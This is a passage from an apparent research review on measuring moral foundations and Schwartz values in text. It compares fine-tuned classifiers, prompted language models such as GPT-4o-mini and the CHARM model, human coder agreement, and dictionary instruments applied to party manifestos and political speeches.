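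Given only the sentence, the base DeBERTa scored 0.260 in this study, which used a threshold of 0.18 for every value. The same model scored 0.293 on the same sentences in *Beyond Independent Labels*, which used similar training settings but set a separate threshold for each value. The difference of 0.033 is larger than the gain from adding the document, so better thresholds might have improved the score as much as the extra context did.

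### Using the order of the values

The methods so far decide on each value separately, although Schwartz's theory predicts which ones fit together. Yeste and Rosso tried to use this by placing the 19 values at equal distances around a circle and choosing the whole set of labels at once. They call this step decoding. It leaves the trained classifier unchanged and picks the set with the highest total:

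total = sum of the labels' margins + bonuses for neighbouring values − 0.2 for each opposing pair

A label's margin measures how far its score p is above its threshold t:

margin = ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(t / (1 − t))

Suppose both thresholds are 0.30, and the classifier gives a sentence 0.60 for power–dominance and 0.32 for benevolence–dependability, which is on the opposite side of the circle. The margins are 1.25 and 0.09. The thresholds alone would assign both labels. The decoder compares 1.25 for dominance alone with 1.25 + 0.09 − 0.20 = 1.14 for the pair, where 0.20 is the penalty for combining opposing values, and drops dependability. Dependability would have needed a score above 0.34 to stay. The theory therefore affects only close cases, and a text that clearly expresses two opposing values can keep both.

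The decoder changed the labels of about 2.5% of the test sentences. Macro F1 barely changed, from 0.293 to 0.294, partly because the researchers considered only settings that kept F1 within 1% of the original on the validation texts. Their own measure of how badly the predictions fit the circle improved, falling from 0.563 to 0.548. It stayed at about 0.563 when the values were put in a random order or linked by how often they occur together.

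Yeste and Rosso treat this contrast as evidence that the true order matters. However, they scored every version against the true circle, and there is no reason to expect a decoder that follows a random order to improve on that measure. The result shows that the decoder works as they built it to, but not that the new labels are closer to what the coders saw. Using the circle during training didn't help either, with a macro F1 of 0.296 for the true order and 0.295 for a random one.

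Confusions between neighbouring values may also be rarer than the theory suggests. In the decoding study, only 19% of the false alarms were within two steps of a correct value, although Yeste and Rosso's earlier error analysis describes most mistakes as confusions of this kind. Many of the other false alarms were probably in sentences where the coders had found no value, and knowing the order of the values can't prevent those.

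### Setting the scores beside human agreement

The ValuesML experts had an alpha of 0.49 for the 19 values, and the best macro F1 on the same collection is 0.39. These numbers are on different scales, so their ratio doesn't measure how good the best program is compared with an expert.

Unlike F1, alpha is corrected for chance, but the bigger difference is in which sentences each score includes. The experts' alpha covers only passages that two of them had both marked. A program's F1 also falls when it flags a sentence in which the coders found no value, or misses one in which they did.

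In a made-up example, two experts read the same 1,000 sentences and each assign one value to 500 of them. They both mark 350 of the sentences and choose the same value for 200 of those, an agreement of 57%. But if the first expert's labels were the correct answers, the second expert's precision and recall would both be 200/500, so the F1 would be 0.40.

This is F1 for all labels counted together, which gives common values more weight than macro F1 does. The plain classifier in the decoding study scored 0.34 on it. The classifier assigned about 11,700 labels to the test sentences, and judging from its F1, roughly 3,450 of them were correct. That is 29% of its own labels and 41% of the coders' labels. To find out how an expert would do on the same test, researchers would have to score one expert's labels against the final ones for every sentence, including those the expert left unmarked.

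## Prompting a language model, and moving to new kinds of text

Classifiers usually do worse on kinds of text that were missing from their training data. Skórski and Landowska fine-tuned one DeBERTa model on tweets and another on Reddit comments, then tested both on each platform. On tweets, the Twitter model averaged an AUC of 0.89 across the five moral foundations, and the Reddit model averaged 0.76. On Reddit comments, the Reddit model averaged 0.87 and the Twitter model 0.78. For both platforms, they counted a label as present if any coder chose it, so a different counting rule can't explain the drop. However, different coders labelled the two collections, so some of the drop may come from differences between the coders rather than the texts.

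Prompting a large language model may get around this problem. A zero-shot prompt only describes the task, and a few-shot prompt adds a handful of labelled examples. Neither requires a training set, and a researcher can switch from moral foundations to Schwartz's values just by rewriting the prompt.

### Adapting a trained classifier

Researchers have also tried to make trained classifiers work better on new kinds of text, which is known as domain adaptation. *Large Language Models meet moral values* (Bulla, De Giorgis and colleagues, 2025) summarises several attempts. Liscio and colleagues (2022) tested classifiers across the subjects of the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, and theirs is one of two studies that Bulla and colleagues cite as evidence that classifiers perform significantly worse on unfamiliar data. A classifier trained on ordinary tweets still worked on an extremist forum,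 but less well.

MoralBERT's adversarial training comes from DAMF, a data fusion framework. DAMF combines several labelled datasets and weights the training loss to offset differences in how common the labels are. ME2-BERT, from 2025, uses events and emotions as additional training signals.

Adversarial training can remove useful information. If one platform really does contain more appeals to purity, training the vectors to hide the platform may also remove some of the evidence for purity. These methods still need labelled texts, and the finished classifier can only assign the labels in its training data.

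### Asking for all the labels at once

In earlier studies, researchers usually prompted models about one moral foundation at a time. Chen and colleagues found that a single prompt covering all five worked better, and they recommend it as the MoVa method. In the prompt, they describe the text as "morality-related", list the five foundations with both poles (such as "Care/Harm"), and ask the model for a 1 or a 0 for each foundation. They ran it mainly on GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, and on DeepSeek-V3, a larger model with downloadable weights.

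A 1 or a 0 is enough to calculate F1, but AUC needs a graded score. Chen and colleagues took this from the probabilities that the language model gives to its possible next tokens. If "1" has a probability of 0.697 and "0" has 0.301, the score is:

0.697 / (0.697 + 0.301) = 0.70

If the opposite answer isn't among the 20 most likely tokens, the score is 1 or 0. DeepSeek's own service didn't return usable probabilities, so the AUC results for MoVa all come from GPT-4o-mini.

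Chen and colleagues report that F1 on Reddit comments rose from 0.21 to 0.43 for authority and from 0.14 to 0.38 for sanctity. The lower figures probably come from an earlier study by Rathje and colleagues, which Chen and colleagues say used GPT-4. When Chen and colleagues repeated the baseline with GPT-4o-mini, they got 0.17 for authority and 0.26 for sanctity. The improvement for sanctity is therefore smaller when both prompts run on the same model.

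The baselines are also very low. The table compares them with a program that flags every comment, whose F1 depends only on how common each label is. The last column is for a test described below.

| Foundation | Comments with the label | F1 if every comment is flagged | One label per prompt | One label, other four supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 26.5% | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Fairness | 29.5% | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
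| Loyalty | 11.1% | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Authority | 19.2% | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| Sanctity | 9.8% | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.35 |

For care, fairness and authority, asking about one label at a time gave a lower F1 than flagging everything. GPT-4o-mini probably answered "no" too often, so any prompt that made it answer "yes" more often could have raised F1. But that can't fully explain the advantage of the single prompt for all labels, which also had significantly higher AUCs across five foundations and three collections, because AUC doesn't depend on the threshold for a "yes".

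Chen and colleagues think the single prompt helps because each label carries information about the others. They tested this with a classifier chain, in which each decision takes other labels as input. GPT-4o-mini again judged one foundation at a time, but the prompt now included MoVa's answers for the other four. F1 rose by about as much as it had with the single prompt, and the order of the labels hardly mattered.

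This supports their explanation, but the labels may have helped simply by showing GPT-4o-mini that the comment had moral content. The foundations are only weakly correlated in the labelled data (0.12 to 0.24). Also, of the original prompts, only the MoVa prompt described the text as "morality-related". A fairer test would keep that wording and ask for a single label.

### Definitions, examples and written reasoning

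Adding definitions of the foundations, labelled examples or words from moral dictionaries to the MoVa prompt did not significantly improve results. Asking GPT-4o-mini to reason in writing before answering made its AUC significantly worse. The way the score is calculated may explain this. Once the model has written that a text is about harm, it will almost certainly answer "1" for care. Many texts then get nearly the same score, which makes it hard to rank them, and AUC measures how well the scores rank texts.

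Other studies also found little benefit from written reasoning. *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), which tested whether models and people recognise moralising passages, found that asking models for explanations increased their agreement with each other but not their accuracy. The models that gave the most consistent answers across prompts were among the least accurate.

Examples can help weaker models. When Bulla and colleagues added 12 labelled comments to their prompt, F1 rose from 0.34 to 0.41 for the 7-billion-parameter Mistral and from 0.43 to 0.48 for the larger Mixtral. Definitions may matter more for less familiar theories. When Chen and colleagues applied the seven categories of Morality as Cooperation to descriptions of different societies, the prompt with definitions had the highest F1 for four categories and the plain prompt for two. Moral Foundations Theory is probably so common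 in training data that GPT-4o-mini can apply it without an explanation.

### Prompting for Schwartz's values

Chen and colleagues developed their prompt on moral foundations, then rewrote it for Schwartz's values and tested it on three collections.

The first contains short arguments from four regions. On the American arguments, GPT-4o-mini reached a macro F1 of 0.44, beating a BERT model trained on American arguments. DeepSeek-V3 did best on those from Africa, China and India. These figures aren't comparable with the macro F1 scores given earlier for other collections, because Chen and colleagues followed the dataset's own formula, which averages precision and recall separately over the values, then combines the two averages. Suppose one value has a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.2, and another has a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 1.0. Each has an F1 of 0.33, so the usual macro F1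 is 0.33, but the dataset's formula gives 0.60.

The second collection consists of language models' answers to provocative questions. Two models fine-tuned on it were more accurate than MoVa on familiar material, but both versions of MoVa were the most accurate (0.87) on material from a new source. The third collection is a set of everyday scenarios, each of which supports, opposes or is unrelated to a given value. DeepSeek-V3 was the most accurate overall (0.64) and led on five of the ten values, while a fine-tuned BERT led on three and GPT-4o-mini on two.

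All of these prompts included definitions. The prompt for the arguments was especially detailed, and entries such as "Have a good reputation" closely follow the specific values the crowd workers had judged. The results therefore show what a model can do when given something close to the coders' instructions, rather than just the name of a theory. Prompting did less well on the ValuesML sentences, where a fine-tuned DeBERTa beat every prompted model that Yeste and Rosso tried.

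Chen and colleagues also ran MoVa on psychological questionnaires, in which each item was written to measure one value. GPT-4o-mini found the intended value every time, but in 17 of the 40 items on a Schwartz questionnaire it found others as well. For example, it labelled an item about being curious as both self-direction and stimulation. Chen and colleagues see this as a weakness of the items and suggest rewording them. The extra labels could equally mean that GPT-4o-mini assigns neighbouring values too freely.

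### CHARM

Fu and Rizoiu's CHARM, released in September 2026, combines a language model with fine-tuning. It is built on Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and works as follows:

1. A small set of added weights, about 0.56% of the model's size, adapts Llama to the five moral foundations. The training data are tweets, Reddit comments, news sentences and the multilingual MFTCXplain tweets.
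2. A second component learns from the passages that MFTCXplain's annotators highlighted. It gives those words more weight when CHARM combines the word vectors into one vector for the text.
3. The eMACD dictionary scores the text on the seven types of cooperation. CHARM learns which of these scores matter for which pole of each foundation, and adds the result to the text's vector.
4. Another component estimates the probability that the text is hate speech and uses it to adjust the vector.
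5. A final layer produces ten scores, one for each virtue and vice pole.

Fu and Rizoiu removed the parts one at a time to see what each contributes. The table gives F1 on four kinds of text that weren't in the training data: debate arguments, crowd-written rules of everyday conduct, similar rules about chatbots' replies, and vignettes that psychologists wrote to illustrate one foundation each.

| Version | Arguments | Everyday rules | Chatbot rules | Vignettes |
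|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full CHARM | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Without cooperation scores | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Without highlighted passages | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Without hate speech | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.65 |

The cooperation scores seem to matter most. On arguments and vignettes, AUC also fell by 0.07 without them, so CHARM ranked those texts less well. But on the two sets of rules, AUC rose by 0.02 without them. The lower F1 there must come from thresholds that suited the texts badly, so it isn't evidence that the cooperation scores help CHARM rank rules of conduct. It's somewhat surprising that a word-counting dictionary helps an 8-billion-parameter model at all.

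Fu and Rizoiu also retrained CHARM without each of its four training collections in turn. Without Reddit, its average AUC over nine test sets fell from 0.83 to 0.63, and they conclude that Reddit contributes the most. These results look unreliable, and some of the runs probably failed for reasons other than the missing data, such as unsuitable settings. Without the Twitter corpus, CHARM's AUC on tweets was only 0.55, although it had still trained on Reddit comments, news and the MFTCXplain tweets. Skórski and Landowska's much smaller DeBERTa reached 0.76 on tweets after training on Reddit comments alone.

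### Familiar and unfamiliar text

The table compares the AUCs of all these approaches, as reported by Fu and Rizoiu, who took most of the figures for other people's models from Chen and colleagues. Mformer, CHARM and the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini were trained on texts like those in the first three columns. MoralBERT was trained on tweets but not on news.

| Instrument | Tweets | Reddit | News | Arguments | Everyday rules | Chatbot rules | Vignettes |
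|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoralBERT | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Mformer | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | – | – | – | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| CHARM | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| MoVa (GPT-4o-mini) | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Plain prompt (Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters) | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.88 |

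Mformer scores 0.89 on tweets, against 0.77 for MoVa, but 0.81 on vignettes, against 0.96 for MoVa. Mformer was trained on thousands of the Twitter coders' decisions, including their quirks, which helps only on tweets those coders labelled. GPT-4o-mini could draw only on what its earlier training covered about the theory, which suits the vignettes because they are close to textbook examples.

The vignettes are an easy test for a prompted model. There are only 132 of them, about 20 for most foundations, and Chen and colleagues' version includes only those on which at least 60% of about 30 raters agreed. They have been public since 2015, so GPT-4o-mini may have seen them during training. MoVa led Mformer by only 0.01 on arguments, but by 0.05 to 0.06 on the two sets of rules, which are probably the better guide to new text.

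CHARM comes closest to doing well on everything. It beat Mformer on every kind of text except tweets and was about level with MoVa on three of the four unfamiliar kinds. Plain prompting looks worse overall, but the Qwen model had the highest F1 of all on the vignettes (0.79, against 0.69 for MoVa and 0.67 for CHARM). Its AUC may be weak partly because yes-or-no answers without probabilities can't rank texts finely.

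Chen and colleagues also tested how much training data a language model needs before fine-tuning helps. Fine-tuned on 50 or 300 examples, GPT-4o-mini often did worse on unfamiliar text than with the prompt alone. Fine-tuned on 30,000, it beat Mformer in 17 of 20 comparisons (five foundations on four kinds of text), but the prompt alone still had the best score in 12 of the 20.

Prompting doesn't always do better on unfamiliar text, though. In Skórski and Landowska's study, DeBERTa trained on Twitter and tested on Reddit, or the reverse, had a higher F1 than Claude Sonnet 4 in eight of ten comparisons. The two platforms are fairly similar, so this was a smaller shift than the one from tweets to vignettes. The scoring also favored DeBERTa. Its published recall and miss rate don't add up to 1, so they must come from different thresholds, apparently chosen to suit each measure, whereas Claude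 gave a single yes or no.

### Language models and human coders

Three studies from 2025 reached seemingly opposite conclusions about how language models compare with people.

Bulla and colleagues tested six language models on Reddit comments. They compared each human coder with the majority vote of the *other* coders, then scored the models against the same votes. On comments about everyday life, GPT-4 had a weighted F1 of 0.66 and the coders averaged 0.59. The best coder for each foundation was still slightly ahead of GPT-4, at 0.71 against 0.69. (For authority the best coder's lead was enormous, but recall there moves in steps of 0.25, which suggests that only four comments had the label.)

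Bulla and colleagues explain that GPT-4 could beat people at recognising human values because the "correct" label is an average of human judgements, and GPT-4 was closer to that average than a typical individual was. Their selection of texts also made the task easier. They left out all the comments on French politics because coders agreed too little, as well as comments that only one person had labelled and those that some coders called moral and others nonmoral. That left 5,594 of nearly 18,000 comments.

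Skórski and Landowska's July study found that language models miss a great deal of moral content. A month later, however, *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) concluded that language models usually rank among the top quarter of annotators and miss far less of it than people do. Both studies tested Claude Sonnet 4 on the Twitter corpus.

| Foundation | Missed, July | Missed, August | False alarms, July | False alarms, August |
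|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 25% | 7% | 34% | 36% |
| Fairness | 32% | 9% | 20% | 26% |
| Loyalty | 68% | 20% | 8% | 19% |
| Authority | 58% | 15% | 14% | 25% |
| Sanctity | 65% | 8% | 10% | 12% |

The main difference is how the researchers decided which labels were correct. In July, a tweet counted as expressing loyalty if at least one coder said it did. In August, they used a statistical model that jointly estimates how often each coder misses or wrongly assigns a label and how likely each label is to be correct given everyone's votes, so a single coder's vote could be outweighed by the others.

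The researchers also added the language model to the calculation as one more annotator. Suppose one of three coders marked a tweet for loyalty and Claude didn't. That counted as a miss in July, but in August three of the four annotators had said "absent", so Claude was probably right. If Claude did mark the tweet, its annotation made the label more likely to count as correct. Each human coder had labelled only some of the texts, while Claude labelled all of them. The model's effect on the labels should be strongest for news, where the collection has only about 1.3 human annotations per text. News is also where DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick ranked highest.

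For this reason, Bulla and colleagues' study, which kept each tested coder and the models out of the reference labels, is better evidence that language models outperform people than the much larger August study is. A combination of the two would be even more convincing.

Skorski and Landowska also asked an expert to review posts in which the language model had found much more moral content than the coders had. The expert agreed with the model in most cases. But the published examples show that Claude could apply labels loosely. It assigned all five foundations to a comment about a therapist who broke a confidence, including sanctity, on the grounds that confidentiality is sacred. The review also can't show how often the model is wrong overall, because it covered only posts with this kind of disagreement.

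The July result and Bulla and colleagues' result are compatible. One study compared language models with a classifier trained on the coders' own labels, and the other compared them with individual coders. A language model can be closer to the coders' consensus than most individual coders are, and still be further from it than a classifier trained on thousands of examples.

### Prompt wording

Small changes to a prompt seem to matter little. When Chen and colleagues replaced "involves" with "is relevant" or reordered the foundations, the AUCs changed by about 0.01. Five repeated runs gave almost identical results because the team had set GPT-4o-mini to give its most likely answer every time.

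Larger changes to the prompt can matter a lot, particularly for F1. On Reddit comments, GPT-4o-mini's F1 for sanctity was 0.38 with the MoVa prompt and 0.12 in Skórski and Landowska's July study. Bulla and colleagues compared a single prompt that asked for everything with a two-step version that first asked whether the comment was moral. The two-step version raised F1 from 0.50 to 0.55 for GPT-4 and from 0.24 to 0.43 for Mistral, but lowered it slightly for GPT-3.5, so the best prompt may depend on the model. GPT-4 had been labelling too many comments as moral, and the extra question removed some of these false positives.

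### Which model, and at what price

The choice of model can make more difference than the prompt's wording. With the same MoVa prompt on Reddit comments, the average AUC was 0.80 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.69 for Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and 0.58 for a small DeepSeek model, which often didn't answer in the required format. Newer models aren't always better. In the August study, GPT-5 mini did much worse on news than the older Llama 4 Maverick for every foundation.

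Most of the published evidence comes from models that are now old. CHARM's developers, writing in September 2026, still used GPT-4o-mini for their main comparison with prompting. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) tested models released that year, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, but it studied the models' own moral sensitivity. Nobody seems to have published a test of 2026 models against human value labels. The newer models may well do better than GPT-4o-mini, though disagreement between coders limits how high any model can score.

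Companies also update and withdraw their models, so a researcher may be unable to repeat an analysis a few years later. A downloadable model such as Llama avoids this problem if the researcher keeps a copy of the weights. A study that uses a commercial service should at least record the exact model version, the date, the settings and the full prompt.

Some services refuse to process certain texts. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service rejected about 10% of the tweets that Skorski and Landowska sent it, citing abusive or sexual language. Losing these tweets can bias a study, because hateful tweets probably express different values from the rest. The models in their main results refused less than 1%.

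Prompting a small model is cheap. Chen and colleagues report that running MoVa on GPT-4o-mini costs about $0.07 per 1,000 input tokens, and Fu and Rizoiu repeat similar figures, but this must be a mistake, since OpenAI charged $0.15 per *million* input tokens. The figure is much more plausible as the cost per 1,000 texts, which would make a million posts cost about $70. Asking for all the labels at once also saves money, because it takes one request per text instead of five. Claude Sonnet 4 cost 20 times as much per input token as GPT-4o-mini in 2025. CHARM has no fee per text and took about an hour to train on two graphics cards, but users need hardware that can run a model with 8 billion parameters.

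## When instruments disagree about the same texts

Researchers seldom have human labels for their own texts, so they often pick a ready-made instrument and trust its scores. If the instruments all measure the same moral foundations, a manifesto that ranks high for care on one should also rank high on the others, and the choice of instrument shouldn't matter much.

### Six instruments and 810 manifestos

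In *Moral Foundation Measurements Fail to Converge on Multilingual Party Manifestos*, Stecker and Hopp (2025) tested this on 810 manifestos by 324 parties in 29 countries, containing 961,455 sentences. The originals were in English, Spanish, German or Dutch. For the main comparison, they used English versions of all the manifestos, including translations supplied by the Manifesto Project, which collects party programmes.

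They scored every sentence with six instruments: the original Moral Foundations Dictionary (MFD), MFD 2.0, the crowd-based eMFD, DDR (similarity to seed words), CCR (similarity to questionnaire items) and MoralBERT. Hopp had led the development of the eMFD. For CCR, they used questionnaire items for the virtues and short descriptions of wrongdoing for the vices. They averaged the sentence scores to give each manifesto ten scores per instrument, one for each virtue and each vice.

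They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which depends only on how two sets of scores rank the texts:

tau = share of pairs ranked in the same order − share ranked in opposite orders

Leaving ties aside, a tau of 0.6 means that two instruments rank 80% of manifesto pairs in the same order, compared with the 50% expected by chance (a tau of 0).

Averaged over the foundations, tau was close to zero for most pairs of instruments. The MFD and its extension, MFD 2.0, were the clear exception. CCR also correlated slightly with MoralBERT and the eMFD. The eMFD did not correlate with the two older dictionaries, although all three look up words.

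The instruments also differed in how each one's ten scores related to each other. The coefficient of variation in the table is the standard deviation divided by the mean, so a low figure means all the manifestos got similar scores.

| Instrument | Mean score | Coefficient of variation | Tau among its own ten scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFD | 0.05 | 0.93 | hardly any correlation |
| MFD 2.0 | 0.06 | 0.89 | hardly any correlation |
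| eMFD | 0.05 | 0.19 | mostly 0.3 to 0.5, but negative between virtues and vices |
| DDR | 0.43 | 0.07 | mostly 0.6 to 0.9 |
| CCR | 0.06 | 0.57 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| MoralBERT | 0.04 | 1.19 | −0.5 to 0.5 |

With DDR, a manifesto that scored above another for care would typically also score higher for betrayal or degradation, in 80% to 95% of pairs. DDR's ten scores therefore seem to measure mostly the same thing, possibly because its seed words, such as "compassion", "fidelity" and "depravity", are nearly all abstract. A manifesto full of general principles would then be closer to all ten seed-word lists than one full of railway lines and tax rates.

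The eMFD's correlations have a simpler explanation, because each of its words counts towards all five foundations.

DDR's mean of 0.43 is a cosine and the MFD's 0.05 is a share of words, and neither measures how much of a manifesto is moral. DDR's high mean is therefore not a sign that it finds much more moral language than the dictionaries do, although Stecker and Hopp interpret it that way.

### Translated texts and translated instruments

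Three of the instruments could also score the manifestos in their original languages. For these, Stecker and Hopp compared the English version's scores for the translated manifestos with the translated version's scores for the originals.

Tau was mostly around 0.6 for CCR and above 0.6 for DDR. For the MFD it ranged from 0 to a little over 0.5, and the German version did especially badly on authority and sanctity. (Stecker and Hopp's discussion names DDR as the least consistent across languages, but this contradicts their own results.)

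CCR's English rankings therefore agreed much better with its Spanish rankings than with the MFD's English rankings. But an instrument's consistency across languages doesn't show that it is accurate, since DDR was also consistent and barely distinguished the foundations.

Some outside evidence supports CCR. The Manifesto Project's coders mark passages about traditional morality, and CCR's scores matched those codes far better than the other instruments' scores did. But agreement on that category is little evidence that CCR can recognise care or fairness.

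### Opposite answers about party ideology

Low correlations might not matter if every instrument led to the same conclusion about politics. Stecker and Hopp checked whether they did by repeating a 2022 study by Linda Bos and Sophie Minihold on party ideology and moral language. Experts had rated the parties on a scale from green, alternative and libertarian to traditional, authoritarian and nationalist. Moral Foundations Theory suggests that parties near the traditional end should appeal more to loyalty, authority and sanctity, and less to care and fairness.

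Expert ratings were available for only 92 manifestos. For each instrument and pole, the researchers ran a regression that predicted the moral score from the party's position, controlling for the year, whether the party was in government and, where possible, the country.

- The eMFD and DDR mostly showed no relationship with ideology.
- The MFD showed one for three of the five virtues.
- CCR showed one for two virtues and one vice.
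- MoralBERT showed one for a few foundations.

The instruments gave contradictory results for fairness. The older dictionaries found less fairness language in more traditional parties, as the theory predicts, while CCR found more. The virtue pole of sanctity also had significant results in both directions.

Six instruments and ten poles make up to 60 regressions, so about three would be significant by chance. An effect that is significant with one instrument but not another is weak evidence of conflict, since two similar estimates can fall on either side of the cut-off. Significant effects in opposite directions are much stronger evidence of conflict.

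The MFD's virtue and vice scores for fairness and loyalty moved in the same direction with ideology. Stecker and Hopp find this puzzling, but we should expect it if both poles appeal to the same foundation, because a party that writes a lot about justice will probably also write about injustice.

CCR's result for fairness could come from its questionnaire items. One of them is about which principle should guide a government when it makes laws. A manifesto with long passages on legislation might resemble that item whether or not it mentions fairness.

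Results also varied between languages. With the MFD, parties nearer the traditional end seemed to use more language from one of the care poles in Dutch- and German-speaking countries, but less in English-speaking ones. This contrast is harder to interpret because the countries' politics differ as well as the word lists.

### Dictionaries compared with trained coders

Stecker and Hopp's main comparison shows that the instruments disagree, but not which one is closest to human judgement. Rehbein, Brauner and colleagues (2025), in *Moral reckoning*, compared dictionaries with human coders on a much smaller set of texts. They extracted what the six parties or alliances then in the German parliament had written about migration, culture and the media in their 2021 manifestos. This gave 18 passages totalling 17,881 words and punctuation marks.

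Two trained linguistics students highlighted everything that a party presented as morally good or bad. One marked 1,084 stretches of text and the other 1,144. About 75% to 80% of one student's highlights overlapped with the other's, but fewer than half began and ended at exactly the same points.

Four coders then assigned moral foundations to the highlighted text. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.56, all four agreed on a label in 51% of cases, and at least three did in 80%. Rehbein and colleagues kept the labels that at least three coders had chosen. They calculated a score for each passage on each foundation, then checked whether passages with high human scores also had high dictionary scores.

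The scores based on the two students' highlights correlated at 0.79 to 0.98, depending on the foundation. This probably overstates how well two independent coders would agree, because the same group of four apparently assigned the foundation labels for both sets, even though the students chose their highlights separately.

The coders found appeals to four foundations, all but purity, and no dictionary correlated significantly with their scores on all four. The abstract's conclusion that none of the dictionaries could capture the coders' trends is a little too strong, because the English version of the Multilingual Moral Political Dictionary, a word list designed for political texts, matched the coders on care, fairness and loyalty, but not on authority. The German version correlated weakly with the coders on two foundations.

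With only 18 passages, a correlation has to reach about 0.47 to be significant at the 5% level, so some of the failures may be modest relationships that the study was too small to detect. The words behind the scores are more convincing evidence of a problem:

- The MFD gave the Greens high authority scores because of words such as "legal", "authorities" and "position". One of the sentences said that non-profit journalism needs legal certainty.
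- "Sickness", "preserve" and "exploited" raised purity scores in passages about culture, where the parties were discussing matters such as sick pay for artists.
- The dictionaries missed phrases that coders had labelled as loyalty, including "preserving Germany's cultural identity".

Only about a fifth of the highlights named abstract values such as freedom. Most described actions or goals, often in ordinary words that a values dictionary is unlikely to include.

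Rehbein and colleagues also showed that the scoring formula matters. They first divided the number of matches for a foundation by all the words in the passage, then by only the moral words. If two 1,000-word passages each contain 10 care words, both score 1% for care under the first formula. But if one also has 10 other moral words and the other has 40, they score 50% and 20% under the second.

| | Passage A | Passage B |
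|---|---|---|
| Care words / all words | 1% | 1% |
| Care words / moral words | 50% | 20% |

The passages get the same score under the first formula but very different scores under the second. With the second formula, hardly any of the correlations between dictionaries, or between dictionaries and coders, were significant. Two studies that use the same dictionary on the same texts can therefore disagree if they use different formulas.

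### Which political differences survived

The sermon study by Graham, Haidt and Nosek found that liberal preachers used more care and fairness words, while conservative preachers used more authority and sanctity words. Frimer, who led the development of MFD 2.0, repeated the study with two larger collections of religious texts and extended it to six collections from politics, the media and organisations. On average, 30% of the original findings replicated, and the effects were 38 times smaller.

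Frimer then combined the results in a meta-analysis with a total sample of 303,680. Positive correlations mean that conservatives used more of the words.

| Foundation | Correlation with conservatism | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.00 | −0.02 to 0.02 |
| Fairness | −0.03 | −0.06 to 0.01 |
| Loyalty | −0.08 | −0.10 to −0.05 |
| Authority | 0.05 | 0.02 to 0.09 |
| Purity | 0.14 | 0.09 to 0.19 |

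Even the largest of these correlations explains only 2% of the variation in word use. The loyalty result is the opposite of what the theory predicts, but it matches the sermon study's word counts before readers corrected them for context. The meta-analysis suggests that this misleading pattern was not due to chance in the sample of 103 sermons.

In *Moral-Language Use by U.S. Political Elites*, Wang and Inbar (2020) used DDR instead of word counts to score 687,360 tweets by members of the US Congress from January 2016 to January 2018. Democrats scored higher than Republicans on all ten poles, by 0.19 to 0.39 standard deviations. The differences grew after Donald Trump won the presidency in November 2016, mainly because Democrats' scores rose.

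They then scored 2.6 million speeches made in Congress between 1981 and 2017. Over this longer period, Democrats scored higher only on the virtue poles of care and fairness, and the other eight differences were not significant. Scores differed more consistently by whether a party was in power than by which party it was. In each chamber, whichever party was in the minority scored higher on seven of the ten poles.

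Stecker and Hopp's results suggest that Democrats may simply have tweeted in more abstract or more emotional terms. If DDR mostly measures one general quality, a party that scores higher on one pole will tend to score higher on all ten. This reading calls for caution, though, because Wang and Inbar used word vectors trained on news, while Stecker and Hopp used vectors trained on Wikipedia, which Garten and colleagues had found to work less well. Also, in the speeches, the *majority* party scored higher on the virtue pole of authority in both chambers, so DDR did separate at least that pole from most of the others.

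In *Lexical Ambiguity in Political Rhetoric*, Kraft and Klemmensen (2023) counted words with MFD 2.0. In 349 British and American speeches, some dating back to 1932, they found no systematic party differences of the kind moral foundations theory predicts. They did find party differences in two other American collections, which are included in the table below.

| Study and texts | Method | Higher among liberals or Democrats | Higher among conservatives or Republicans |
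|---|---|---|---|
| Frimer, religion, politics, media, organisations | word counts | loyalty | authority, purity |
| Wang and Inbar, tweets | DDR | all five | none |
| Wang and Inbar, speeches in Congress | DDR | care and fairness (virtue poles) | none |
| Kraft and Klemmensen, presidential debates | MFD 2.0 | care, loyalty, authority | none |
| Kraft and Klemmensen, senators' newsletters | MFD 2.0 | care, loyalty, sanctity | none |

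(The debate results for care and authority were significant only at the 10% level.)

No difference between liberals and conservatives appears in every row. Most often, liberals use more care language, which the theory predicts, and more loyalty language, which it doesn't. Frimer's findings for authority and purity did not hold in these American political texts. But *From Barack Obama to Donald Trump* found that Republicans appealed more to authority in convention speeches from 2008 to 2020, and to purity in 2020, while Democrats appealed mostly to care. Kraft and Klemmensen had found no clear pattern in convention speeches from 1932 to 2016.

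These studies cover different texts and years, unlike Stecker and Hopp's six sets of scores, so some of their disagreement may reflect real differences between the texts. Wang and Inbar's finding about power suggests that studies of consecutive two-year periods could get different answers even with a perfect instrument.

### The same words in different contexts

Kraft and Klemmensen suspected that counts miss a difference in how the parties use moral words. To look for it, they:

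1. selected the sentences that contained an MFD 2.0 word for a given foundation;
2. removed that word and turned the rest of the sentence into a vector, using a weighted average of its word vectors;
3. calculated the cosine between sentences from different speeches;
4. compared the average cosine within a party to the average between parties.

If sentences with fairness words are more similar within each party than between the two, the parties use those words in different contexts. In Britain, the contexts differed most clearly for fairness, and in party leaders' speeches they also differed for care, loyalty and authority. In the American speeches, they differed only for loyalty, and that difference was significant only at the 10% level. In 1,000 newsletters that US senators emailed to supporters in 2020, the contexts differed for all five foundations. The difference was largest for fairness,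 even though both parties used fairness words about equally often.

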